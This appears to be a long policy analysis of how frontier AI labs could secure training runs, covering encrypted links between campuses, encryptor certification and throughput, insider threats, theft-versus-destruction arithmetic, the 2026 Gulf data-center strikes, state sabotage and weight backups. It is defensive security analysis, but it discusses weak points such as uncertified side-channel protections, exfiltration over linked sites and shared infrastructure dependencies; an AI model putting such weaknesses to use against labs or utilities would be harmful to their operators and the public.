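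A state could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. The Senetas certificate lists RSA and elliptic-curve methods for exchanging keys, which a large enough quantum computer could break. It lists none of the newer methods designed to resist one. This is less worrying for model weights than for diplomatic secrets, because a frontier model will probably be obsolete within a few years. A lab could also deliver secret keys to both ends by hand, which some government encryptors support.

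### Compromised encryptors and keys

Buyers of an encryptor have to trust the company that made it. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The two agencies rigged many of the machines so they could read the users' messages.

The draft would protect each connection by putting at least two encryptors from different suppliers in series at each end. The inner device encrypts the data and the outer one encrypts the result, so an attacker who defeats the outer device finds only more encrypted data. The idea comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose "Rule of Two" is part of a program that lets agencies protect classified data with layers of commercial products. Thiergart and colleagues intend the mix of suppliers to guard against flaws in any one supplier's firmware, hardware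 design, key management or handling of network protocols.

The second device helps less if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of defeating either one. If the failures were independent, it would have a 1% chance of defeating both. But if half of that 10% came from a weakness the devices shared, such as an identical chip, the chance of defeating both would be a little over 5%.

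Shared weaknesses are easy to miss. The Senetas certificate covers the same models under Senetas's own name and under joint names with SafeNet and Thales, so a careless buyer could order from two companies and receive the same model from both. The draft rules this out by requiring different manufacturers, but they can still buy parts from the same supplier.

People who handle the keys are another weak point. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key lists to the Soviet Union for about 17 years before his arrest in 1985, so the Soviets didn't need to find a flaw in the encryption machines. A lab with two layers of encryption would need separate staff for each layer's keys, because otherwise one recruited employee could give away both sets of keys.

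### What the certificates cover

The draft requires encryptors to meet at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible evidence. Level 3 adds stronger physical protection, such as erasing keys when someone opens the case. Independent laboratories test the devices, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart validate the results.

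This standard is for "Sensitive but Unclassified" settings, according to a manufacturer's security policy republished by sec-certs. For classified traffic, the US government has Type 1 encryptors, which the NSA certifies. Thiergart and colleagues call Type 1 the higher standard, though only the government and its contractors have access to it, and suggest that a lab use these devices if the government cooperates. They also leave open whether Level 3 is good enough against the attacker they assume.

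The public certificates have at least one gap that matters against a state. The Senetas certificate marks "non-invasive security" as not applicable. That part of the standard covers attacks that recover a key from signals such as a device's power use, so the Level 3 rating offers no assurance against them. These attacks usually require getting close to the device, so the guards at each site must also keep attackers from getting that close.

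### How many encryptors a link would need

Each link in Epoch AI's ring carries 6 petabits per second in each direction. If one encryptor could handle 800 gigabits per second, the lab would need

6,000,000 / 800 = 7,500 encryptors in parallel

7,500 × 2 in series × 2 ends = 30,000 encryptors per link

No encryptor that meets the draft's minimum seems to be this fast. The fastest Level 3 device appears to be Senetas's, at 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, one link would need 240,000 encryptors. All 23 links would need about 5.5 million, more than the 3.7 million AI chips the links would connect.

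| Encryptor | Speed in each direction | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Senetas CN9120 | 100 gigabits per second | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 |
| Ciena WaveLogic 5 Extreme | Up to 800 gigabits per second | FIPS 140-3 Level 2 |
| Viasat KG-142 | 100 gigabits per second | NSA Type 1 |
| General Dynamics TACLANE with two 400-gigabit modules | Up to 800 gigabits per second | No public sign of NSA certification at this speed |

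Ciena's device is fast enough, but its certified security level is one below what is needed. NIST's *Certificate #4913* (2024) for the device expires on December 8, 2026, though NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows a validation of the same modem under review in November, and its *IUT List* shows Ciena's next generation in testing. PacketLight also announced Level 2 certification for two of its high-capacity optical platforms.

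Government equipment isn't clearly ahead. Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* describes a device certified by the NSA for information up to Top Secret, including intelligence with extra access restrictions. Viasat calls it the only device of its speed in the field. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *GD Mission Systems Receives NSA Contract for High Assurance Ethernet Encryptor* (2022) announced a contract to develop a 400-gigabit encryptor. The company's *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* (2023) reported that the NSA had certified the 10-gigabit model by October 2023 and promised that 100- and 400-gigabit versions would "soon follow". Its *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* now advertises the 400-gigabit version, but the company's operator course covers only the 10- and 100-gigabit models. A lab that wants certified 800-gigabit devices by 2029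 should probably start talking to manufacturers now.

Space would be a problem too. Viasat's encryptor fills one slot in a rack, and each site in the ring would need 240,000 of them for its ends of two links. They would fill about 5,700 racks of 42 slots, while the average site would have 2,200 racks of AI chips. Equally compact 800-gigabit devices would need about 710 racks per site, which is still a lot but not absurd. An 800-gigabit ring would need 690,000 devices, which would cost about $35 billion at an assumed $50,000 each. That is about 15 times the cost of the rest of the network and about a seventh of the cost of the data centers and chips.

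The devices would also break. If each failed once every 20 years on average, one would fail somewhere in the ring every 15 minutes. An encryptor has to fail closed, meaning it stops traffic when it breaks instead of letting it through unencrypted. In a synchronous run, that could stall every site. Spare devices can take over, but Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to arrange them.

These figures all assume separate encryption devices. Ciena builds encryption into the modem that sends light down the fiber, and every long link needs these modems anyway, so one of the two layers might add little hardware. The other layer could run on the AI chips, which the draft already requires to encrypt traffic among themselves inside an enclave. The outgoing traffic on a site's two links comes to about 75 gigabits per second for each of its roughly 160,000 chips, and links between machines in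 a data center already carry several times that. But the chips would first need certification, and current commercial chips fall short of the draft's other hardware requirements.

A lab can also make links easier to protect by choosing a training method that needs less bandwidth. The table gives the number of encryptors needed for one link, with two in series at each end. Its first row uses the top of a range from an older forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*.

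| Speed of the link | Encryptors at 100 gigabits per second | Encryptors at 800 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 petabits per second (older forecast) | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| 6 petabits per second (Epoch AI's ring) | 240,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 petabit per second | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| 400 terabits per second | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| 2.5 terabits per second (low-communication training) | 100 | 16 |

One hundred encryptors fit in three racks. With government help, a lab using low-communication training on a frontier model could secure its links with equipment already used to protect Top Secret traffic. The number of encryptors needed is therefore an obstacle mainly to ordinary synchronous training.

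### An intruder already inside one site

An encryptor can't tell an intruder's traffic from the lab's own. It encrypts both, and the device at the other end decrypts both and passes them on. A US network security rule, reproduced in ATO Pathways' *NET-TUNL-026*, deals with this by requiring a network to decrypt and inspect encrypted traffic from another enclave before letting it in. (An enclave here is any separately protected network.)

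Inspection is much harder when the traffic consists of gradients. A gateway could accept only the expected quantity of numbers in the expected order and reject anything that looks like a command or a login. The lab could also keep the systems that manage its machines off the link. These precautions would make it harder for an intruder to take over computers at the next site. But the gateway has to let gradients through, and subtle sabotage in them is as hard to spot as it is on a couriered drive.

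A thief would use the link mainly to get the weights out. Every site already has the complete weights, so someone who has broken into one has little reason to steal them from another. The bandwidth cap on an isolated campus would delay the thief for months even if all the lab's software had failed, but on a linked campus, a thief who also controlled the encryptors could send the weights out on a cable beyond the fence within minutes, even over the much slower low-communication link.

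A lab that links its enclaves therefore gives up a limit that still works after every other defense has failed, and relies instead on its encryptors and keys never failing at the same time. This seems a stronger objection to links than the danger of wiretaps.

### Classified networks as a precedent

The best evidence against the single-campus view is that governments already send some of their most valuable secrets over long distances. General Dynamics (2014) reported delivering its 100,000th TACLANE-Micro, an encryptor that the NSA had certified for information up to Top Secret. Its users included US agencies, embassies and military command centers around the world, as well as crews in military vehicles. The NSA, which knows a great deal about how states attack such links, evidently considers them safe enough to use.

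Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these networks have resisted attack. The basic design is public and consists of guarded sites, separate networks for different levels of secrecy, and certified encryptors wherever traffic crosses untrusted ground. But governments keep the details and many of the failures secret. There seems to be no public case of a foreign state breaking modern Type 1 encryption, though a state that had done so would have good reason to hide it.

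The best-known failures of recent decades began inside the networks. In 2008, malicious software from a USB drive at a US base in the Middle East spread through classified and unclassified military systems. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst stationed in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from US embassies worldwide. The encryptors between those embassies and Iraq did not prevent this because Manning was an authorized user of the network.

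The volume of traffic is also very different. The TACLANE-Micro handles 100 megabits per second, the speed that General Dynamics Mission Systems' *History of TACLANE Timeline* lists for early models in the family. All 100,000 together could encrypt about 10 terabits per second, or one six-hundredth of the traffic on a single link in Epoch AI's ring. The number of devices is less of a problem, since governments already manage keys for more encryptors than the 30,000 that one such link would need. For low-communication training at 2.5 terabits per second, the precedent is fairly good for both traffic volume and number of devices.

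The comparison with embassy networks is weaker for the damage a breach would do. An embassy doesn't need every secret its government has, and a well-run network restricts what each user can open. Manning's leak was enormous but covered only part of what the US government knew, whereas every site in a training run has the whole model.

Governments also have less choice than labs about linking their sites, because embassies have to be abroad and armies have to move. They accept occasional leaks because they couldn't operate without the network, whereas a lab with one large enough campus can do without the link.

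## Whether one site is easier to steal from or to destroy

A lab that trains on one campus does not need long-distance links, but one disaster could destroy the whole project. Splitting the training across several campuses makes such a loss much less likely, though it gives thieves more places to try.

Some simple arithmetic shows how large the trade-off could be. Suppose that during a training run, each site has a 5% chance of a successful theft and a 5% chance of destruction, and that events at one site don't affect the others. (These are made-up numbers, not estimates of the real risk.) Every site in an ordinary run holds all the weights, so thieves need to succeed only once, while someone who wants to destroy every site has to succeed everywhere. With p as the chance at each site and n as the number of sites,

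chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance of losing every site = pⁿ

Suppose each site independently has a 5% chance of being stolen from and a 5% chance of being destroyed. Using five sites instead of one raises the chance of at least one theft from 5% to about 23%, but lowers the chance of losing every site from 5% to one in 3.2 million.

Nearly all of the protection against total loss comes from the second site. Going from one site to two raises the chance of theft from 5% to 9.75% and cuts the chance of total loss from 5% to 0.25%. Both changes are 4.75 percentage points, so the second site is worth adding if the lab thinks destruction would be worse than theft. A third site adds another 4.5 points of theft risk but removes less than a quarter of a point of destruction risk. A lab might want five sites for their power, but it would struggle to justify them as protection against destruction.

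### Guards, shared flaws and stalled runs

The 23% figure applies if thieves try all five sites. If they could make only one attempt and the sites were equally well defended, the chance of theft would stay at 5%. But the draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker with 1,000 people and several years, which is enough to study every site and concentrate on the weakest.

Splitting a fixed guard budget makes theft more likely. If each of five sites gets a fifth of the money, and this makes a breach five times as likely, the chance at each site rises from 5% to 25%, and the chance of theft from at least one site becomes 76%. A lab could avoid this by spending more, and money probably isn't the main limit. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls for at least $500 billion of extra investment in US AI computing by 2030, but only $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses. Finding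 trustworthy guards and engineers may be harder than finding the money to pay them.

Sites can also share weaknesses, such as the same door locks, cooling software or regional power grid. In one case in the table, half of each site's 5% risk comes from a cause that affects all five sites at once.

| Assumption for five sites | Someone steals the weights | Every site is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 5% | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million |
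| One guard budget split five ways | 76% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half of each site's risk is shared | 14% | 1 in 40 |
| All of the risk is shared | 5% | 1 in 20 |

Shared causes make theft less likely than if the risks were independent, because break-ins at different sites tend to happen together. But shared causes also remove most of the protection against destruction. If half the risk is shared, losing every site is 80,000 times more likely than with independent risks, so a lab shouldn't rely much on the one-in-3.2-million figure.

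A strictly synchronous run benefits even less from extra sites, since it stops when any one of them fails. It would have a 23% chance of stopping with five sites, compared with 5% with one. Software that continues after losing a site, as Decoupled DiLoCo does, would turn most of these stops into slowdowns. The average share of computing lost is 5% with one site or five, but with five there is only about a 2% chance of losing more than a fifth of the total.

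### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes tested how independent the cloud industry's sites were. American Security Project calls the strikes the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers kept physically separate so that one can take over if another fails. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometers of each other.

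The first strike hit a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on March 1 and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the building's power and its backup generators, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. AWS's updates over the next two days, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), reported that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another had landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and power equipment, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

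Two of AWS's three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two. In Bahrain, one zone lost power, and AWS expected to need at least a day to restore it.

That was far too optimistic. TechCentral's *AWS again disrupted by drone attacks in Middle East* (2026) reported a second disruption in Bahrain on March 23. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) recounts that another Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. By April 30 AWS was telling customers that repairs would take several more months. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) cites internal reports that one site had lost 14 server racks and that cooling failures had worsened the damage.

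On September 15, AWS announced that some of the data was permanently lost. In the UAE, it could not restore data stored only in one particular zone of the three, and it was still working on the other two, including the one that had escaped in March. In Bahrain, it could not restore data stored only in that region. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* quotes AWS's explanation that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". AWS hasn't disclosed how much data customers lost.

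AWS said most customers had already resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Careem, a ride-hailing company based in Dubai, moved its services to other regions overnight. The news outlet EnterpriseAM also moved, and restored its missing data by hand from its own computers. Some banks and government agencies had a harder time because local law required them to keep their data in the country (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*).

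Separate buildings with separate power supplies were enough protection against an ordinary fire or equipment failure, but not against a war. Bahrain and the UAE are hundreds of kilometers apart, but even that distance was too small, since both came under attack. The customers who did best had copies in Europe, Asia or the United States.

Spreading training across nearby campuses gives a lab little protection against a regional disaster. A single tornado or grid failure could affect more than one of Google's neighboring sites around Omaha. Either would be unlikely to affect both of Microsoft's campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, though a war that reached one might well reach the other.

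The strikes also show that an ordinary security perimeter does little against an attack from the air, so a campus hardened against theft can still be easy to destroy. Chan notes that the guards, fences and cameras at AWS sites are there to stop intruders, not missiles. The same is true of the guards and interlocking doors in the draft SL5 standard.

### How exposed a campus in the United States would be

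No publicly known attack seems to have destroyed a data center in the United States. The closest to a serious attempt may be a Texas man's 2021 plot to bomb an Amazon data center in Virginia. He tried to get the explosives from an undercover FBI agent and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

Official warnings have become more frequent since then, but many are vague. In a late 2025 bulletin described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), police judged that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centers. The police had been monitoring social media posts that criticized the facilities, but such posts are weak evidence of a plot. SOFX, summarizing a Wired report, describes a more specific warning from a Northern Virginia intelligence center that anti-government extremists had done some planning for attacks on data centers and other infrastructure.

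The FBI warned police in 2026 that Iran aspired to attack California with drones. Fortune (2026) reports that it remains unclear whether Iran could organize a large assault on the United States.

The documented incidents are mostly small. In November 2025, anarchists set fire to the construction site of an AI data center in Meudon, France, according to Lubrano (2026), who sees a growing pattern of anti-technology violence in Europe and North America. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data center. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point cites two incidents in April 2026 as signs that an old pattern of violence against new technologies may be returning. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* adds that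 a data center gives people angry about AI a physical place to direct their anger.

The American Security Project goes further and describes protesters attacking generators with homemade explosives, but doesn't say where or when. It rightly notes that data center owners rarely have to report intrusions, so there may have been more incidents than outsiders know about.

A well-guarded campus should be able to handle a lone attacker or a small group. These incidents therefore do little to weaken the case for concentrating training, and may strengthen it slightly, since the same budget buys better guards for one campus than for five. The equipment outside the fence is more worrying.

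In 2013, gunfire at a substation near San Jose, California, did about $15 million in damage. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, though repairs took almost a month. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for several days. A utility can often keep a city supplied by rerouting power around a damaged substation, but this would be much harder for a single customer that needs a gigawatt at one point on the grid.

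### Shared power, gas and cooling

Extra sites help only if they don't depend on the same supplies. In June 2016, bad weather knocked out one regional substation, and several AWS facilities in Sydney lost utility power at once. Backup power worked at most of them, but it failed at one, where many servers went down.

Gas can fail over a much larger area. In December 2022, a winter storm helped leave about 90 gigawatts of power plants, many of them gas-fired, unavailable at once in the eastern half of the country. The 23 gas-powered sites in Epoch AI's ring could all lose power on the same cold night, even though they would look independent on a map. A single campus with its own gas turbines is also vulnerable, because it may rely on one pipeline. Storing backup fuel on site would help, but enough fuel to run several gigawatts for a week would take up a lot of space.

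A state with access to many utilities could also cause failures at several campuses instead of having to choose one. The American Security Project says Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, has spent years gaining access to American utilities so that it could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 compromised organizations, including 13 gas pipeline operators.

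Cooling can give separate sites the same weaknesses. Many large data centers get their water from small municipal utilities with few security staff, and neighboring sites may share a utility. Even distant sites may have the same controllers, because only a few vendors supply the systems that run cooling, power distribution and fire suppression. A flaw in one vendor's product could then affect every campus a lab owns.

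A lab could reduce these risks by building its own substation, storing cooling water and buying each site's control systems from a different vendor. These measures would be easier to pay for at one or two campuses than at 23. Dispersal makes the most sense when the lab checks what each site depends on, rather than counting sites.

### Would a rival state attack an AI project?

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make the best-known argument that states would sabotage a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a country with far superhuman AI could dominate every other country, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rival states would see both outcomes as threats to their survival, so they would try to stop the project. They would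 spy on it, then sabotage it quietly, and if that failed they might launch open cyberattacks or bomb the data centers.

Since each leading country could sabotage the others' AI projects, Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the threat to deter all of them from racing for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They think sabotage is fairly easy, partly because huge data centers are hard to hide, and they recommend building them away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

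Critics doubt that deterrence by sabotage would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025), in a RAND commentary, question the comparison and whether states could count on sabotage to stop a project. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that rivals might not be able to tell how close a project was to success. They could miss a breakthrough that needed little extra hardware, or attack because of one that never happened. A strike on a data center also does far less damage than a nuclear exchange, which would destroy a country. The strike destroys chips and buildings, and the project can start again if the weights and the researchers survive elsewhere.

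If Hendrycks and his coauthors are right, putting the whole project on one campus looks dangerous. Spreading it across several would offer little protection against a state able and willing to bomb one campus in the United States, because that state could probably bomb five. In June 2025 the US struck three Iranian nuclear sites in one night, one of them deep inside a mountain. Extra campuses offer more protection against a state that can manage only one or two attacks.

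Spreading training across several sites could lead a rival to attack sooner. A rival that knows it can stop a project at any time can wait and see how dangerous it becomes. If the project is about to move to a dozen hidden sites, the rival may decide to attack while it still can. This gives governments a reason to prefer a visible campus, even though the lab would rather have one that nobody could attack.

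If the critics are right that states couldn't rely on sabotage, open attacks become less likely and theft matters relatively more, which favors one campus. The Gulf strikes don't settle the dispute. They make data centers a plausible wartime target, but they are poor evidence that a state would start a war to stop a training run. Iran was already at war and under bombardment, and according to Haranas, its Revolutionary Guard justified the strikes by citing Amazon's support for the US military.

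### Tampering with a run

Unlike a bomber, an attacker who secretly damages a model doesn't have to reach every site, because tampering at one spreads to the rest. With the same 5% chance at each site, five sites give a 23% chance of a corrupted model, equal to the chance of a stolen one. Thiergart warns that sabotage will overtake theft as a concern. The sabotage he describes is gradual, so his warning is partly an argument for fewer sites.

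A single isolated site isn't safe from tampering either. The Stuxnet software, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the US and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Natanz was guarded and had no internet connection, and its owners had good reason to expect an attack.

A second site could help detect tampering if it had separate staff and machines. The training campus would save its state at regular intervals, and the second site would rerun a random sample of steps and compare the results. Suppose it rechecks 1% of all steps and an attacker has altered 500 of them. The chance that every altered step escapes the check is

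0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

so the lab would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one, for about 1% more computing. But chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and a patient attacker could try to hide changes among those differences. The check would also miss poisoned training data, because both sites would process the same bad data and get the same answer. And the second site would need the weights, so it would be one more place to steal them from. A separate team on the main campus could do the same work without that drawback, though an attacker who controlled the whole campus might fool both teams.

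### What the US did with its nuclear material

The US government has faced a similar choice with weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Energy told its sites to prepare for stronger attackers, which made each site much more expensive to guard. The department responded partly by moving the most dangerous material to fewer places. It removed such material from Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico in 2008 and from Lawrence Livermore in California in 2012. In 2010 it opened a $549 million fortified store for highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

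This is decent evidence that professionals who fear theft above all prefer fewer sites, but not that concentration works by itself. In July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, reached the outer wall of the new storage building, and painted slogans on it before a guard arrived.

The government has taken the opposite approach to making plutonium cores for warheads. It once made nearly all of them at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. Production there stopped in 1989 after safety and environmental violations, and the country went more than three decades without making cores in large numbers. The government now plans to make them at two sites, Los Alamos and Savannah River, partly so that trouble at one wouldn't stop production.

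The precedent supports both concentrating and duplicating a training campus. The weights resemble the uranium, which is safer in fewer places, and the chips resemble the factory, which a country may want to duplicate. But weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so the theft wouldn't show up in an inventory, as missing uranium should. Copying the weights also lets a lab protect them from destruction cheaply, without building a second campus.

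### Why one campus still needs a copy elsewhere

If a lab keeps every copy of its weights on one campus, a large enough fire could erase months of work. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files. The system had no outside backup because officials had considered it too large to copy.

A trillion model weights take up two terabytes. To resume training rather than just run the model, a lab also needs the optimizer's records, which can bring the total to about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a trillion weights. That fits on one 30-terabyte drive. Epoch AI's hypothetical model, with 72 trillion weights, would need about 34 such drives.

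The lab has to make this copy of the weights before it is needed. AWS urged its Gulf customers to move their data out while part of the region was still working. A lab under the bandwidth cap in the draft SL5 standard couldn't send its weights out over the network in time, because the transfer would take months. Someone would have to carry drives out, perhaps during an evacuation, when guards would find it hardest to tell a courier from a thief.

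The copies needn't be very frequent. A lab that made one every two weeks would lose at most 14 days of training if its campus burned down. Rebuilding the campus would take far longer, probably a year or more. AWS's customers recovered quickly because Amazon had working servers in other regions, whereas a lab with one campus may find nobody with a spare gigawatt of chips. To keep training on schedule, the lab would need access to a second campus as well as a backup. It could own one that normally does other work, or arrange in advance to take over someone else's.

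Fewer copies also mean fewer shipments to guard. But the lab should keep several older versions, because the latest may already be affected by tampering. If an attacker began altering a run on day 20 and the lab found out on day 60, only a copy from before day 20 would be clean.

The vault that holds these drives contains everything a thief wants. If it were as easy to rob as the campus, it would raise the chance of theft from 5% to 9.75%, as much as a second training site would. But a vault should be far easier to defend, because it needs no AI chips, engineers, cooling plant or network connection, and its doors may stay shut for two weeks at a time. If the lab could get the chance of theft from the vault down to 0.5%, the total would be about 5.5%, a small increase to accept for not losing the model in a fire.

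Encryption makes the vault safer still. Nobody has to use the weights there, so the drives can stay encrypted the whole time, with the key kept elsewhere. The lab could divide the key among five people so that any three can recover it. One corrupt employee then couldn't unlock the drives, and the backup would still be readable if two of the five died. At least three of them should normally be away from the campus, along with their parts of the key, because a fire that destroyed the weights on campus could otherwise make the backup unreadable too.

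## What the limit costs a lab that adopts it alone

A lab that keeps its campuses unlinked gives up computing power, which a vault can't replace, though it can save the lab's weights. How much the lab gives up depends on where its chips already are, and some labs have concentrated them far more than others.

### How much of each lab's computing is on one campus

Epoch AI estimates each site's computing capacity in H100 equivalents and lists the companies that use it, so anyone can calculate the share of a lab's capacity at its largest site. Epoch AI's latest figures cover the five biggest campuses and show that Colossus 2, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power, has overtaken New Carlisle. For smaller sites, the table uses Epoch AI's June data, which includes some projections for the autumn.

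| Lab | Largest campus | Capacity there (H100 equivalents) | All the lab's tracked sites | Share on the largest campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amazon's sites only) | New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1.5 million | 55% |
| Meta | Prometheus | 770,000 | 1.55 million | 50% |
| OpenAI (including sites shared with Microsoft) | Abilene | 1,019,000 | 2.6 million | 39% |
| Google | Pryor (North) | 310,000 | 2.2 million | 14% |

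On these figures, the same rule would leave Anthropic with about half its computing for a single run and Google with a seventh.

The shares depend heavily on which sites count. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which lowers its share to 46%, and a site at Lake Mariner that it shares with the Emirati company G42, which lowers it to 40%. It also uses part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's site data doesn't show how much. OpenAI's share would rise to 87% without the sites it shares with Microsoft. Google's would rise to about a fifth if its neighboring Columbus and New Albany campuses counted as one. The table leaves out SpaceXAI because Colossus 2 is the only tracked campus it still uses itself, so by this measure it would lose no capacity under the rule.

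Untracked sites are a bigger problem, since the database misses more than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides a check by estimating each lab's total computing at the end of 2025 from power disclosures, financial filings and other evidence. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100 equivalents, of which New Carlisle supplied 39%, though the uncertainty in Anthropic's total alone means the share could be anywhere from 27% to 56%. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, and Google's largest tracked site at the time would have supplied 13% of that. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, of which 14% was at Abilene.

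So a year ago OpenAI's computing was about as spread out as Google's. Abilene has since quadrupled, but OpenAI also planned to roughly triple its spending on computing in 2026. If its fleet tripled as well, Abilene now holds about a fifth of it, half the share in the table. The estimates for Anthropic and Google are more reliable.

Some of this capacity would never have gone into training. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's computing, because Google rents out much of the rest or needs it for other products. If DeepMind had half of Google's tracked capacity, including all of Pryor, 29% of DeepMind's capacity would be on that one campus.

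A lab can also change the share of its computing capacity at one campus by changing where it builds. In June, Epoch AI projected that Google's Goodnight campus would reach 2 million H100 equivalents in October 2027. If Google's other sites grow as projected, Goodnight would hold 38% of the company's tracked capacity. But such projections often slip. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus campus to reach 1 million H100 equivalents by October 2026, and its latest figure is 770,000.

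### From missing chips to months

A shortfall in computing is easier to judge as a delay. Suppose rivals double the computing in their largest runs every T months, and the limit holds a lab to a fraction f of what they use. The lab will match its rivals' current level after d months, when its own computing has grown by a factor of 1/f:

f × 2^(d/T) = 1

d = T × log₂(1/f)

If T is seven months, the time it takes the record for computing at a single site to double, a lab with half the computing is 7 months behind and a lab with a quarter is 14 months behind. The growth rate is uncertain, and Epoch AI's range implies doubling times of about 5 to 10 months, which would put a lab with half the computing that far behind. OpenAI's total computing grew about 17-fold in two years, doubling about every six months, so seven months seems a reasonable middle value.

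Applying the formula directly to the shares above assumes that a lab would otherwise use all its chips for one run, which no lab does. If the run would use a fraction u of the lab's chips and the largest campus holds a fraction s, then f is s/u, and there is no delay when s is larger than u.

| Lab | Delay if the run would use all its tracked computing | Half of it | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
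| Anthropic | 6 months | None | None |
| Meta | 7 months | Almost none | None |
| OpenAI | 9 months | 2 months | None |
| Google | 20 months | 13 months | 6 months |

The last column is probably closest to current practice. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing to serve users and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments, not final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the total. This is a yearly average, so a 100-day run could take a much larger share while it lasted.

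A lab that had adopted the limit in 2026 would have lost almost nothing on a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Astra's pretraining probably took about 250,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of Abilene's present capacity and a seventh of what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Even Google's Pryor site could have held the run, with a little capacity left over.

The delay stays the same from year to year only if the lab's campus grows as fast as its rivals' runs. If the campus doubles every T_c months instead of every T, the delay after t months is

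d = d₀ + t × (1 − T/T_c)

where d₀ is the delay at the start. A lab whose campus doubles every 10 months, while rivals double every 7, falls another 3.6 months behind each year. If the campus has run out of power and can only replace old chips with ones that are 40% more efficient each year, its computing doubles about every 25 months and the lab loses almost nine months a year. A lab could easily live with the limit for two years and find it ruinous after five.

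### Why the delay might be shorter

A lab with fewer chips can reduce its delay by training for longer. With half the chips, a 100-day run takes 200 days and produces the same model, so the lab finishes about three months late instead of seven. With a quarter of the chips, it finishes ten months late instead of fourteen. With a seventh, the run takes 700 days, and the delay is 20 months whether or not the lab trains for longer. A longer run also risks using outdated methods and occupies the campus when the next run should start.

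Better methods also make chips less important. Suppose that each year researchers need only a third as much computing to get the same result, while rivals' computing grows 3.3-fold. Together, these gains would increase effective computing about tenfold a year, doubling it every 3.6 months. A lab with half the chips but equally good methods would trail by 3.6 months, about half the lag the simple formula gives.

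The comparison may also exaggerate what the lab could have done without the limit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing from cloud companies. Amazon's sites for Anthropic mainly use Amazon's Trainium chips, while the Colossus campuses use Nvidia's. Combining them in one synchronous run would be hard even if nobody objected to linking the campuses by cable, so Anthropic may be giving up a giant run that it couldn't have done anyway. The lab also hasn't wasted the money it spent on the other campuses, since they can still do other work.

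### Why it might be longer

The estimate of 3.6 months assumes that the lab's research goes as well as other labs' research. But the draft SL5 standard's restrictions on daily work, such as its ban on interactive coding in the enclaves, would slow researchers down. A 10% slowdown would lose the lab about five weeks of progress a year, even if the campus had all the power it needed.

Automated research could make the gap grow faster. A lab with a weaker model gets less research help from it, so the lab finds improvements later and its next model is weaker too. The delay formula leaves out this effect because it assumes the same growth rate for every lab.

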